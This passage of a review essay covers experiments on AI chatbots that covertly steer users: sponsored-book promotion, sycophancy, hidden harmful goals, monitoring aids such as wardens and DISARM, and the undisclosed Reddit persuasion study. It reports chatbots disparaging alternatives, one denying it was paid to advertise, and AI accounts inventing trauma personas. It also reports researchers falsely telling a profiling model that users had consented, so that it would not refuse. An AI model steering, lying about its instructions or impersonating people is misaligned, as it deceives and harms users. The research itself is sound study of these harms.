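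People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the neutral chatbot had little influence. The persuading chatbot raised the share of people who picked one by 38.8 percentage points compared with the search page. People didn't seem to feel pushed. Satisfaction, which the researchers measured with statements such as "I felt in control of the shopping process", was slightly higher with the persuading chatbot than with search (4.16 against 4.00 out of 5).

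In the labelled version, participants learned at the start that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label marked each promoted book. The share who chose a promoted book was 5.7 points lower than in the unlabelled version, a reduction of about 15% in the 38.8-point effect. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The labels may have helped somewhat, but even a fall of 15.2 points would have removed only about 39% of the effect, less than the political warnings did on most estimates. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to the two versions, which weakens the comparison. The unlabelled group took part in January 2026 and the labelled group in February.

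Both unlabelled versions of the persuading chatbot had instructions never to mention sponsorship. One also had instructions to avoid raising suspicion, for instance by describing all the books at similar length. This made it harder to detect but 20.5 points less persuasive, a drop over three times as large as the one the labels caused. On these figures, the phone shop would sell more £45 plans with a pushy, labelled chatbot than with a discreet, unlabelled one.

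The chatbot's methods may help to explain why the labels achieved so little. Salvi and colleagues used three AI models to classify what the chatbot wrote about each book. It praised sponsored books with superlatives or emotional language almost every time, but it also made the alternatives sound worse. It was 55 percentage points more likely to attach caveats to the other books than to the sponsored ones, and 42 points more likely to describe them flatly. Both predicted a sale better than anything the chatbot wrote in favour of a sponsored book. This is only a correlation, since the chatbot may have behaved differently with customers who were easier to persuade. But if much of the persuasion comes from making the alternatives sound worse, a label on the sponsored product does not disclose it. A "Promoted" tag on the £45 plan, for example, would not warn the phone customer about a lukewarm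 description of the £12 plan.

### The second choice

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot produced real conviction, because people it had merely pressured would have given up the book more readily. A simpler explanation is that people whom the chatbot steered usually got a book about as suitable as the one they would otherwise have picked. The researchers chose the sponsored book at random from five that matched the participant's request, and the catalogue came from lists of readers' favourites. The phone customer, by contrast, would get a plan that costs £33 a month more than the one she needs.

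The researchers then told everyone what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. Of the 404 people who had used the unlabelled, pushy chatbot, about 152 (37.6%) had kept their book the first time. Roughly one in six of these, 26 people, now gave it up for the dollar, while five people switched from the dollar to the book. The share keeping the book fell to 32.4%. In the search group, about one in thirteen of those who had first kept the book gave it up.

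This is the closest these studies come to testing whether people endorse a choice once they know how they were led to it. Most of those who had kept their book still preferred it to a dollar, which is a limited form of endorsement. They could not swap it for a different book, and the average title cost $7.40, so a participant could resent the steering, wish she had picked something else and still sensibly keep what she had. The majority who had already taken the dollar had no book to give up, so their second choice reveals very little about what they thought of the chatbot.

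Other features of the offer could make regret look larger than it was. Some people may have been annoyed enough at the deception to give up a book they still wanted to read, since it was only a bonus. In a pilot, nearly everyone took the cash when researchers offered two dollars, so participants can't have cared very much about their books. The result therefore doesn't show how many people would stand by a two-year contract. To find that out, researchers would have to let customers choose another plan after learning about the sales goal.

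After the debriefing, the labelled group changed their minds about as often as the others. The share who kept their book fell by 5.0 percentage points, although these participants had known from the start that the chatbot would promote some books. They evidently learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the warning and labels.

### A label that half the users missed

In another experiment on advertising, many people didn't notice the label. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and had 179 people in the United States use it for tasks such as planning meals and writing a cover letter. Participants thought the study was about the chatbot's personality. The chatbot showed no advertisements to about a third of them and worked products into its answers for the rest. Half of those who got advertisements also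 saw a small "Sponsored" link under each answer that contained one.

About half of the people who had the link did not notice it, and no more than four of the 58 clicked on it. Clicking opened a window that explained why they were seeing the advertisement and could show the profile the system had built of them. Many participants noticed brand names but took them for ordinary suggestions, and some mistook the links to advertisers for references. When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, people rated its answers more credible and helpful with unlabelled advertisements than with none. They rated the labelled version lower than the unlabelled one.

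*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) concludes from this study that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising. The evidence is suggestive, but the groups were small, with about 30 people for each combination of model and label, and the researchers measured what people thought of the chatbot, not what they bought. The study can show that people overlook a conventional label, but not whether those who notice it are harder to influence. According to *LLMAdBench* (2026), a collection of test cases for advertisements in chatbot answers, there has been little systematic research on how disclosure affects users.

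Participants were more likely to complain to the chatbot than to click on the link. About 18 asked it about the advertisements or told it to stop, for example by asking it to remove Nike from an answer. GPT-4o tended to comply, while the older GPT-3.5 struggled to. One participant reported that the chatbot said no when asked whether it was being paid to advertise. Tang and colleagues recommend building explanations and advertising controls into the conversation, since that is where people look for them. This would make advertisements easier to contest, provided the chatbot's answers about its instructions were true.

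### Warnings about flattery

A chatbot can also influence people through sycophancy, by taking their side even when they are wrong. Chatbots are 49% more likely than people to affirm a user's point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. The figure comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which also found that a sycophantic chatbot left people more certain that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to make amends.

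In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning could prevent this. They analysed data from 2,610 people who had been in a dispute like one of four examples, such as leaving someone out or interfering in someone else's business. Each participant talked with GPT-4o for eight turns about their own dispute. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and not to suggest any action, such as an apology, unless the participant asked about it.

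One group saw no notice. The second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI. This banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The third group's banner added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth group saw the same warning, plus a sentence about the harm such validation does to people's relationships and well-being.

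The two warnings about sycophancy made people think slightly less of the chatbot. Trust fell by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the warning and the kind of trust, and perceived objectivity fell by 0.11. People also said they were less likely to use the chatbot again. But they felt just as understood and cared for as people who saw no warning. Their belief that they had been in the right fell by only 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, and their willingness to apologise or make amends hardly changed.

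The paper's title is slightly stronger than these results support. Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. The intervals for the two warnings included reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20 in people's belief that they were in the right, so the experiment did not rule out an effect large enough to matter. Perceived objectivity also fell barely more than this belief did, although only the fall in perceived objectivity was statistically significant. The evidence of little effect on making amends is firmer, at least for the longer warning, where the interval excluded improvements above 0.09.

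One also cannot calculate what share of the chatbot's influence the warnings removed, although one can for the books. Every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have thought after talking to a franker one.

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which disclosure changed how people rated AI-generated content more readily than what they selected or shared. In one study, labels on AI-generated social media posts changed people's beliefs about whether AI was involved but had little effect on how they engaged with the posts. A company that tests a warning by asking users whether they trust the chatbot less could therefore wrongly conclude that the warning protects them.

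### Why the political warnings did better

By most estimates, warnings about political chatbots removed roughly half of the chatbots' influence. These experiments differ from those on books and flattery in many ways, so nobody can be sure which difference matters, but some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

The political warnings may have worked because they told people something new. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, disclosing the chatbot's purpose raised people's awareness of a persuasion attempt by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, while the AI label did not raise it. The book labels were also informative, raising the share of people who reported bias from 22% to 40%, but people's choices changed little. New information therefore does not seem to be enough to make a warning work, though it may be necessary.

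The labels might still have worked on the people who took them in. Sixty per cent of the labelled group reported no bias, even though the researchers had told them the chatbot would promote certain books. Some may not have thought of open promotion as bias. But if the labels affected only the additional 17.6% of people who reported bias, a fall of 5.7 points in the whole group would mean a fall of about 32 points among those people, which would cancel most of the chatbot's effect on them. This is a rough calculation from an uncertain figure, but it means the experiment doesn't prove that people who notice a sales pitch can't resist it.

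Salvi and colleagues suspect that the "Sponsored" labels changed little because they identified a product but not the chatbot's method. The British disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, which included its method. People may have understood that a book was sponsored without realising that the chatbot was arguing for it and against the others. The debriefing supports this explanation, since even the labelled group learned something from it. But the explanation is still a conjecture, because none of these experiments showed shoppers the chatbot's instructions. It also fits the other results poorly. The warning about sycophancy described the chatbot's method quite plainly and still changed little, while Orchinik and Rand's general warning about political persuasion worked about as well as one that revealed the chatbot's goal.

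Low stakes could explain the book result. Wood and Quinn found that warnings had almost no effect when a topic concerned people less, and participants choosing a free e-book may have had no reason to make an effort. But low stakes don't explain why the warnings about flattery did no better than the book labels, since most people presumably care more about a quarrel with a friend than about housing policy.

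Part of the difference may lie in how the researchers measured influence. The political experiments recorded opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, where even a small amount of doubt shows up. A choice between books changes only if doubt pushes the favourite below the runner-up. For example, a customer might rate the sponsored book 9 out of 10 after the chatbot's pitch and the next best 6. If the label lowers her rating of the sponsored book to 7, its lead shrinks from three points to one, but she still chooses it. Nobody can check this explanation with the published results, because participants did not rate the books they turned down. If the explanation is right, it would matter for the phone customer, who also has to pick a single plan.

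Ibrahim and colleagues propose that flattery is hard to discount because it concerns a person's view of herself, not a claim about the world. It may work by making people feel understood, and the warnings did not weaken that feeling. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users in general but doubt that it happens to them. The researchers did not test these explanations.

Two other findings suggest that the subject of the conversation is not what matters. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju, in which warnings also failed to stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in discussions of politics. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users who updated their beliefs perfectly rationally and had no feelings to flatter, but a sycophantic chatbot could still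 lead them into false beliefs. Warning them did not solve the problem, according to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*. A simulation cannot show how real people behave, but this one suggests that warnings about flattery could fail even when emotion plays no part.

It may matter more whether the chatbot is arguing against the person or agreeing with her. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the chatbot usually opposed what participants already thought, so someone who became suspicious could return to her earlier opinion. Most people who ask for a book recommendation have no earlier opinion of the five books they are shown. This explanation would fit all the results, but it too is a conjecture, and the British experiment offers it little support. In that experiment, people who already opposed the policy argued back more than those who favoured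 it, but the disclosure did not significantly widen the difference.

Falling back on an earlier opinion doesn't help against flattery. A user who discounts everything the chatbot wrote in her favour is left with what she thought of the quarrel before, which was probably that she was right. To think differently, she would need to hear how the quarrel looked to the other person, which a banner doesn't include.

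## Experiments on help during the conversation

A second AI that reads the conversation as it happens could tell a user things that a banner leaves out. It could point out how a quarrel might look to the other person. Just after the chatbot recommends the £45 plan, it could tell the phone customer that the £12 plan covers four gigabytes, which would help her contest the advice before she acts on it. Researchers tested three such tools in 2026, and all three made chatbots with hidden goals less influential. There is much less evidence on how these tools affect good advice, and the tool with the most striking result relied on information that an outside helper would not have.

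### Hidden goals and unaided users

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested how well people defend themselves without help. They had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with GPT-4o. Some decided about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful purchase, much like the £45 plan, exceeded the buyer's budget and had features she didn't need. Participants rated the options, talked with the chatbot for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

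One version of the chatbot tried to help people, and another had a hidden goal of steering them to a particular harmful option. In the emotional decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the hidden-goal chatbot and 12.8% with the helpful one. In the financial decisions, the share was just over 60% with the hidden-goal chatbot. The paper gives two figures for the helpful one, 28.3% and 35.8%, so the gap was at least 24 percentage points.

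Another version of the chatbot had the same hidden goal plus a list of manipulative tactics from psychology, and people switched about as often as they did without the list. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm. That slightly overstates the result, because even the chatbot without the list was given participants' personality scores and told to consider their vulnerabilities. Still, a shop evidently doesn't need an expert in manipulation to write instructions that have this effect.

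Of the people who discussed purchases with the chatbot that had a goal but no list of tactics, 86.8% found it helpful and only 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. The researchers didn't ask about motives, so others may have had suspicions they didn't report.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied more ordinary conversations. They asked 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to choose a question they might really ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing, and discuss it with GPT-4o. In some conversations, the chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as promoting the belief that investing more money is generally beneficial, even when the investments are risky. A harmful goal roughly doubled the odds that participants moved towards the belief being promoted.

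### A private adviser

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden", a second language model that reads each message from the chatbot and then either sends the user a short private note or sends nothing. The warden cannot see the chatbot's instructions or private reasoning, and it cannot block or change the chatbot's messages.

In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI's help. They chose a job candidate, a business strategy to present to a board, and a fund to invest in. They also decided how much of their computer a coding assistant could access. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund that earned the broker a high fee. In the other two, it gave honest help. Some participants had a warden throughout, and the rest had none.

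The AI achieved its hidden goal in 65.4% of conversations without a warden and 30.4% with one. The drop was 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for computer access and 38 for the board presentation. The 19-point drop for hiring was not statistically significant.

In one of the investment conversations, the broker kept pushing a fund after the user had worked out that another had a higher expected return. The warden's note to her said "Stick to your calculations on Expected Value". A note like that helps someone use her own reasoning to contest bad advice. The warden may also have helped just by making people more wary, as a warning before the conversation does. In simulations where AI models played the users, notes that explained the problem reduced manipulation by 23 points more than bare risk alerts, but nobody has repeated that comparison with people. The simulated users also followed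 the warden's advice much more closely than real users did.

The warden was a weaker model than the chatbot it monitored. In the simulations, a weak warden reduced the hidden-goal chatbots' success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%, and a warden as capable as the chatbot reduced it to 10.8%. So the phone customer may not need a better AI than the shop's.

Wardens also raise false alarms. When the AI was honest, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. The warden sometimes mistook a fair discussion of a candidate's weaknesses for steering, and it treated an honest broker's interest in expected returns as suspicious. Some false alarms did little harm. When an honest coding assistant asked to read a folder, users whose warden objected usually offered to upload the specific files instead, which seems a sensible compromise even though it counted as a failure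 in the experiment.

### How common manipulation must be for a warden to help

Whether a warden does more good than harm depends on how often chatbots manipulate people. Let *p* be the share of conversations that are manipulative. On the experiment's figures, a warden prevents a harmful choice in 35.0% of those conversations (65.4 minus 30.4) and spoils a good choice in 8.6% of the others. If making a harmful choice and losing a good one are equally bad, the warden helps on balance when 35.0 × *p* is greater than 8.6 × (1 − *p*), which is true when *p* is above 8.6 ÷ 43.6, or about 20%.

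| Manipulative conversations | Harmful choices prevented, per 1,000 conversations | Good choices lost, per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 | 84 |
| 5% | 18 | 82 |
| 20% | 70 | 69 |
| 50% | 175 | 43 |

A harmful choice can cost more than a missed good one. The phone customer loses £792 if the sales chatbot succeeds, whereas a false alarm might make another customer turn down an honest suggestion that would have saved her £79. If a harmful choice costs ten times as much as a missed good one, the threshold falls to about 2.4%.

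These thresholds are rough, mainly because the 8.6-point drop is uncertain. Wachowiak and colleagues report no significance test for it, and with only about 120 honest conversations in each group, the true drop could plausibly be close to zero or almost twice as large. If both kinds of error count equally, a 2-point drop would put the threshold at about 5%, and a 17-point drop at about 33%. In the simulations, the warden reduced honest AIs' success by 14.8 points and hidden-goal AIs' success by about 22, which gives a threshold of 40%. The calculation also leaves out the annoyance of false alarms and the risk that people who get many of them will stop reading the notes.

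Nobody knows what share of real conversations is manipulative in this sense. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, found that when assistants risked distorting a user's view of reality, they most often did so by validating what the user already believed. Users often sought this validation. We can learn little about such cases from the warden experiment, because its participants wanted to make a good decision and had no reason to resent a correction.

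People can choose when to use a warden, so an average over all conversations may matter less than it seems. The phone customer could switch it on when she talks to a seller and leave it off when she asks for a recipe. For a customer with light data use, every conversation with this shop is manipulative, so a warden would be worth using there even if it raised many false alarms elsewhere.

### Alerts that leave the decision to the user

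A helper can also draw attention to a message without advising the user what to do. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat and barks when a language model detects one of five dark patterns. The alert shows the suspected pattern and a question about what the chatbot has just written.

In an experiment on planning a trip and a presentation, researchers compared how often five groups of 30 people accepted recommendations that came with a dark pattern.

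| Help participants received | Accepted the chatbot's recommendation |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing beforehand, plus writing an example | 59.3% |
| Alerts during the chat, which users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alerts during the chat, which required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the alerts that users could dismiss made a statistically significant difference. The researchers had expected the written reply to help by making people stop and think, but it showed no added benefit. It may not have made the alerts worse either, since the two groups with alerts did not differ significantly.

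One of the choices closely resembled the phone customer's. The chatbot warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than another one nearby. Half of the participants without help chose the recommended hotel, compared with 13% of those who got alerts they could dismiss. For most of the other choices, accepting the recommendation was less clearly a mistake. If a chatbot compliments a traveller's taste and then suggests a museum, the museum may still be worth a visit. Some of the drop in acceptance may therefore have come from people rejecting good suggestions. Participants also faced no real consequences for a bad choice.

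The alerts changed people's choices without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Participants with alerts they could dismiss flagged 4.3% of the manipulative messages, compared with 3.7% for those without help, and afterwards they reported no greater awareness of dark patterns. They may have seen no need to flag a message after reading an alert about it, but that would not explain why their reported awareness was no higher. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

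### Naming the tactic and the hidden goal

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, gave users much more detail. They had 488 Americans discuss a topic with a chatbot that pursued a harmful hidden goal, adapted from those in the study by Shen and colleagues. For 238 participants, a notice after the chatbot's third reply said that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tool called DISARM tagged replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When a user clicked on a reply, DISARM highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the name of the tactic, how it might affect the reader and which hidden goal it could serve.

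Without DISARM, participants moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. With it, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points, with a 95% interval from 7.9 to 16.3. The reduction was larger than for most of the political warnings, but the experiment cannot show which part of the tool caused it. The opening notice was a general warning, and the labels also disclosed the chatbot's intent.

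Participants with DISARM also trusted the chatbot less, rating its good intentions at 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 in the other group. Lower trust was sensible with this chatbot, but the experiment did not include an honest one, so it has no figure comparable to the warden's 8.6-point penalty.

The researchers sorted DISARM users' 1,927 messages into 16 kinds of response, in five groups. Some messages fitted more than one group.

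| Response | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Going along with the chatbot | 40.5% | Thanking it, or giving a short answer |
| Disputing what it wrote | 28.4% | Demanding citations |
| Redirecting it | 24.0% | Asking for other options, or refusing a request |
| Expressing doubt or emotion | 7.0% | Admitting to unease, or insulting it |
| Confronting its intent | 4.6% | Asking whether it was being manipulative |

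People disputed the advice about six times as often as they challenged the chatbot's intent, even though the tool had told them about that intent. Disputing the advice may be more useful. The phone customer learns more by asking why four gigabytes isn't enough than by accusing the chatbot of having a sales target, because the chatbot has instructions to hide the target. The table probably understates how much people resisted after the warning, because it covers whole conversations and participants wrote about three of their roughly eight messages before the notice appeared.

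People who went along with the chatbot more often also moved further towards its goal, although the correlation was modest (0.28). People who are hard to persuade may argue more, so the correlation doesn't show that arguing back protected those who did it.

The chatbot in this experiment was also fairly easy to resist, because it had instructions to back off when a participant pushed back. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes the opposite behavior in a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged an AI's analysis, it responded with more elaborate arguments and emotional appeals instead of reconsidering. A label might help less against a chatbot that behaves like that.

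### Detecting manipulation from the text alone

Before each reply, the chatbot had to write a private plan that named the tactic it would use and the goal it would serve. DISARM showed users the relevant parts of that plan. No outside tool would have this advantage, because a shop that hides its sales goal from customers is unlikely to publish its chatbot's plans.

Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the conversation alone. Two of the researchers and an AI classifier each labelled the same 100 replies. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two researchers scored between 0.35 and 0.49 with each other. The classifier scored between 0.01 and 0.11 with them, barely better than chance. The 78% reduction is therefore best read as what labels could achieve if someone could make them accurate.

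Detection was easier in AI Watchdog, where the chatbot followed a script with fairly blatant manipulation at set points. Human coders agreed well about which messages were manipulative (0.78 on the same scale). The classifier agreed with the script 92% of the time when the researchers selected it, but only about 80% during the experiment. In the group with alerts they could dismiss, it correctly flagged about 8.7 of the 10 scripted dark patterns per person and raised about 4.1 alerts on other messages. The coders found dark patterns in only 2% of the messages meant to be neutral, so nearly a third of the alerts were probably false.

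AI judges do somewhat better at rating how manipulative a whole conversation is. *CogManip* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.459 between an AI judge's scores and people's scores for 1,680 conversations. The judge's scores therefore account for only about a fifth of the variation in people's scores, though the paper treats the correlation as strong evidence that the judge is reliable. People also used the scoring scale so differently that the researchers had to standardise each person's scores first.

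Even a perfect detector of tactics might not identify which conversations change people's minds. Shen and colleagues applied several existing detectors to their 1,035 conversations, and almost none of the scores correlated with how much participants' beliefs changed. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, with a correlation of only 0.14. Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that the number of manipulative tactics a chatbot uses does not reliably predict its success.

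Shen and colleagues then asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the participant's final belief. The predictions correlated with the actual changes in belief at between 0.38 and 0.46, but they missed by 14 to 17 points on average. Predicting that nobody would change their mind would have missed by 15.7 points. A helper could not use such predictions to decide which individual users to warn.

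A helper might do better to check the advice than to look for manipulation. The phone shop's chatbot can mislead the customer with true sentences, so a classifier may find nothing to recognise in its text. A helper with the price list and her data use could still work out that she is about to overpay by £33 a month. The warden results fit this idea, since the warden helped most with the investment, where participants had the odds and the fees, and least with hiring, where the right answer was more a matter of judgment. The four tasks also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

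### Who should run the helper

If the phone shop ran the warden, the shop could program the warden to ignore the sale of the £45 plan. The underlying model's developer would be more independent, but it would still have a reason to keep a paying client happy. An independent organisation, or software that the customer installs herself, would suit her better, though neither would normally have access to the shop's instructions.

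Whoever runs the helper can also read private conversations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. They warn that a company that monitored conversations on a large scale could find out which users are easiest to steer. In their experiment, people who trusted AI more were somewhat more likely to follow manipulative recommendations and reported less awareness of them. The researchers therefore want such tools to run on the user's device, although their prototype sent conversations to a server they controlled. Running a warden on the device looks achievable, because in simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, one of the models that best combined protection with few false alarms was Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop.

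The helper may also become another persuader. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, and when it misjudged an honest broker, it led some of them to be too cautious. AI Watchdog changed people's choices without measurably raising their awareness, much as a nudge might. Wachowiak and colleagues add that a warden might treat some values or groups of people as more suspicious than others. A helper differs from the shop's chatbot if its user chose it, knows its purpose and can switch it off, but she may still be unable to tell when it is wrong. Poonsiriwong and colleagues want independent audits of the monitor as well as the chatbot. Showing the helper's evidence would also be useful, because the customer can check a price comparison more easily than a claim that someone is manipulating her.

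Smith and colleagues worry that a good helper could become a "protective honeypot", which reassures people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot. Sometimes the best advice is to leave the conversation. Their experiment couldn't test whether DISARM encouraged people to leave, because every participant had to send at least seven messages.

A more basic objection is that people shouldn't have to defend themselves against a product they are using. Smith and colleagues argue that when a user resists, a chatbot should drop its hidden goal or pass the user to another chatbot that has none. In a University of Bayreuth press release (2026) about an experiment on AI investment advice, the economist Fabian Herweg argues that disclosing the use of AI is not enough. Herweg says providers should be required to align their advice with customers' interests and submit to monitoring and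 audits.

This objection is a convincing reason to hold shops responsible, but the tools can still help. Some deployers will break any rules, and fraudsters will ignore them. Legal redress usually comes after the harm, whereas a warden can help before the customer signs. The tools are a poor substitute for duties on the deployer mainly because people have to choose to use them, and a customer who suspects nothing has little reason to.

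## Field experiments on people who did not know

A helper protects only people who think to switch it on. In most of the experiments described so far, participants knew they were in a study, so the results can't show what happens to people who suspect nothing. Two field experiments came closer to ordinary life. In one, AI accounts argued with Reddit users who didn't know about the AI or the study. In the other, people used a chatbot for weeks without knowing that it had a political goal.

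### AI accounts on a debating forum

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to commenters who change their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, anonymous researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in these debates as if people had written them.

The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes three versions of the AI system. In one, language models saw only the post they were answering. In another, they also received the post author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which a separate model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the AI wrote 16 replies, and a model chose one through a knockout tournament. A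 researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and the account typically waited about 15 minutes before posting.

| Type of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, tailored to the author's inferred traits | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, based on the post alone | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human | 3% | 2% to 3% |

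These rates may overstate the AI's lead. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded posts that later disappeared from the forum, leaving 478. People who disliked the debate on their posts may have been more likely to delete them, and the researchers do not report whether they applied the same rule to the human comments. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8%, which is below all three rates in the draft but still well above the human rate. The human rate also reflects real attempts to persuade, because it counts only direct replies to the post's author, which the forum's rules require to challenge the author's view. The two most successful AI versions beat about 98% of the people who commented regularly.

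According to the draft, no user suggested that an AI had written the comments. But The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reports that Reddit gave 21 of the researchers' 34 original accounts "shadow bans" within two weeks, which hid their comments from everyone else.

### Research, an AI partner and profiling

The forum's users had asked for counterarguments, so they had agreed to persuasion more clearly than the phone customer has. But they had not agreed to take part in research, to debate an AI, or to let anyone profile them.

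The study would have lacked users' consent even if students had written every comment by hand. Users could not refuse to take part, and while the study was running they could not withdraw or keep their data out of it.

Even if nobody had recorded the results, the forum's users would still have been debating an AI without having agreed to it. The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI, and in *META* its moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) called it "a decidedly human space". In the experiments on AI labels, people found an argument about as persuasive whether or not they knew that an AI had written it, but those arguments relied mostly on facts. The AI accounts on Reddit also relied on made-up identities. One posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

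In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. It classified 43% as claiming a personal identity and 65% as appealing to first-hand experience. A story about surviving abuse is evidence only if it happened to someone, so a reader who knew that an AI had made it up would have good reason to ignore it. The experimenters' instructions, quoted in Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, told the model that wrote the comments not to lie about facts but allowed it to "make up a persona".

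Only the users who received tailored comments were profiled, and they had not consented to it. Their earlier posts were public, but someone who mentions her church in one discussion and her rent in another has not agreed to let a stranger combine the two to guess how she votes. The researchers told the profiling model that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. This was false, and they presumably wrote it to keep the model from refusing the task. The success rate was only about one percentage point higher with the profiles, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

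### The complaint and the outcome

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university and informed the forum on 26 April. They wrote that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They also objected that the ethics commission had authorised "values based arguments" and the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. The moderators wanted a public apology, a review of how the study had gained approval, and a rule that researchers must get moderators' permission before experimenting on a forum. They also asked the university to advise against publication.

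The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised to coordinate with online communities before future experiments. But it told the moderators that it could not block publication, that the risks were minimal, and that the findings were too important to suppress. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers.

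The researchers at first refused the moderators' request not to publish, but agreed to it within days of the public outcry, according to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025). They later apologised and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

### Whether the research needed secrecy

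The researchers argued that people who know they are in a persuasion study behave differently from the targets of a real propagandist, so "an unaware setting was necessary". They added that their comments made up a tiny share of the forum's traffic and that an ethics committee had reviewed their plans. The committee had advised them to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

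Their point about realism is serious. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's debates, without experimenting on anyone. That method can test how good an AI's arguments are, but not how unsuspecting people respond to them.

Research ethics sometimes allows studies without prior consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst lists the conditions. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge must be worth it. Researchers must also explain to participants as soon as possible what they did and why, and let them withdraw their data. If the study takes place in a community, researchers need permission from whoever is responsible for it, as they would in a school.

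The Reddit experiment clearly failed the last condition, and Hurst thinks the fake trauma therapist probably raised its risk above low. The researchers offered to debrief the forum, but more than a month passed before users learned anything. The value of the knowledge is also doubtful now, because the researchers have given up the data that was supposed to justify the deception.

Permission from the moderators would not have been enough, since they cannot agree to profiling on behalf of each user. Individual consent would also have left gaps, because people who only read the debates were exposed to the invented stories too. Everyone on the forum now has more reason to wonder whether people who say they are survivors or counsellors are telling the truth. Jaidka and Ahmed therefore suggest that researchers consult the community, disclose AI authorship and never impersonate people in such forums.

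Academic researchers at least have ethics committees. Companies are probably running many more such experiments with less oversight, according to *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), by members of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. The members want the public to be able to find out about any experiment on them, whoever runs it.

### Eight weeks with a covert chatbot

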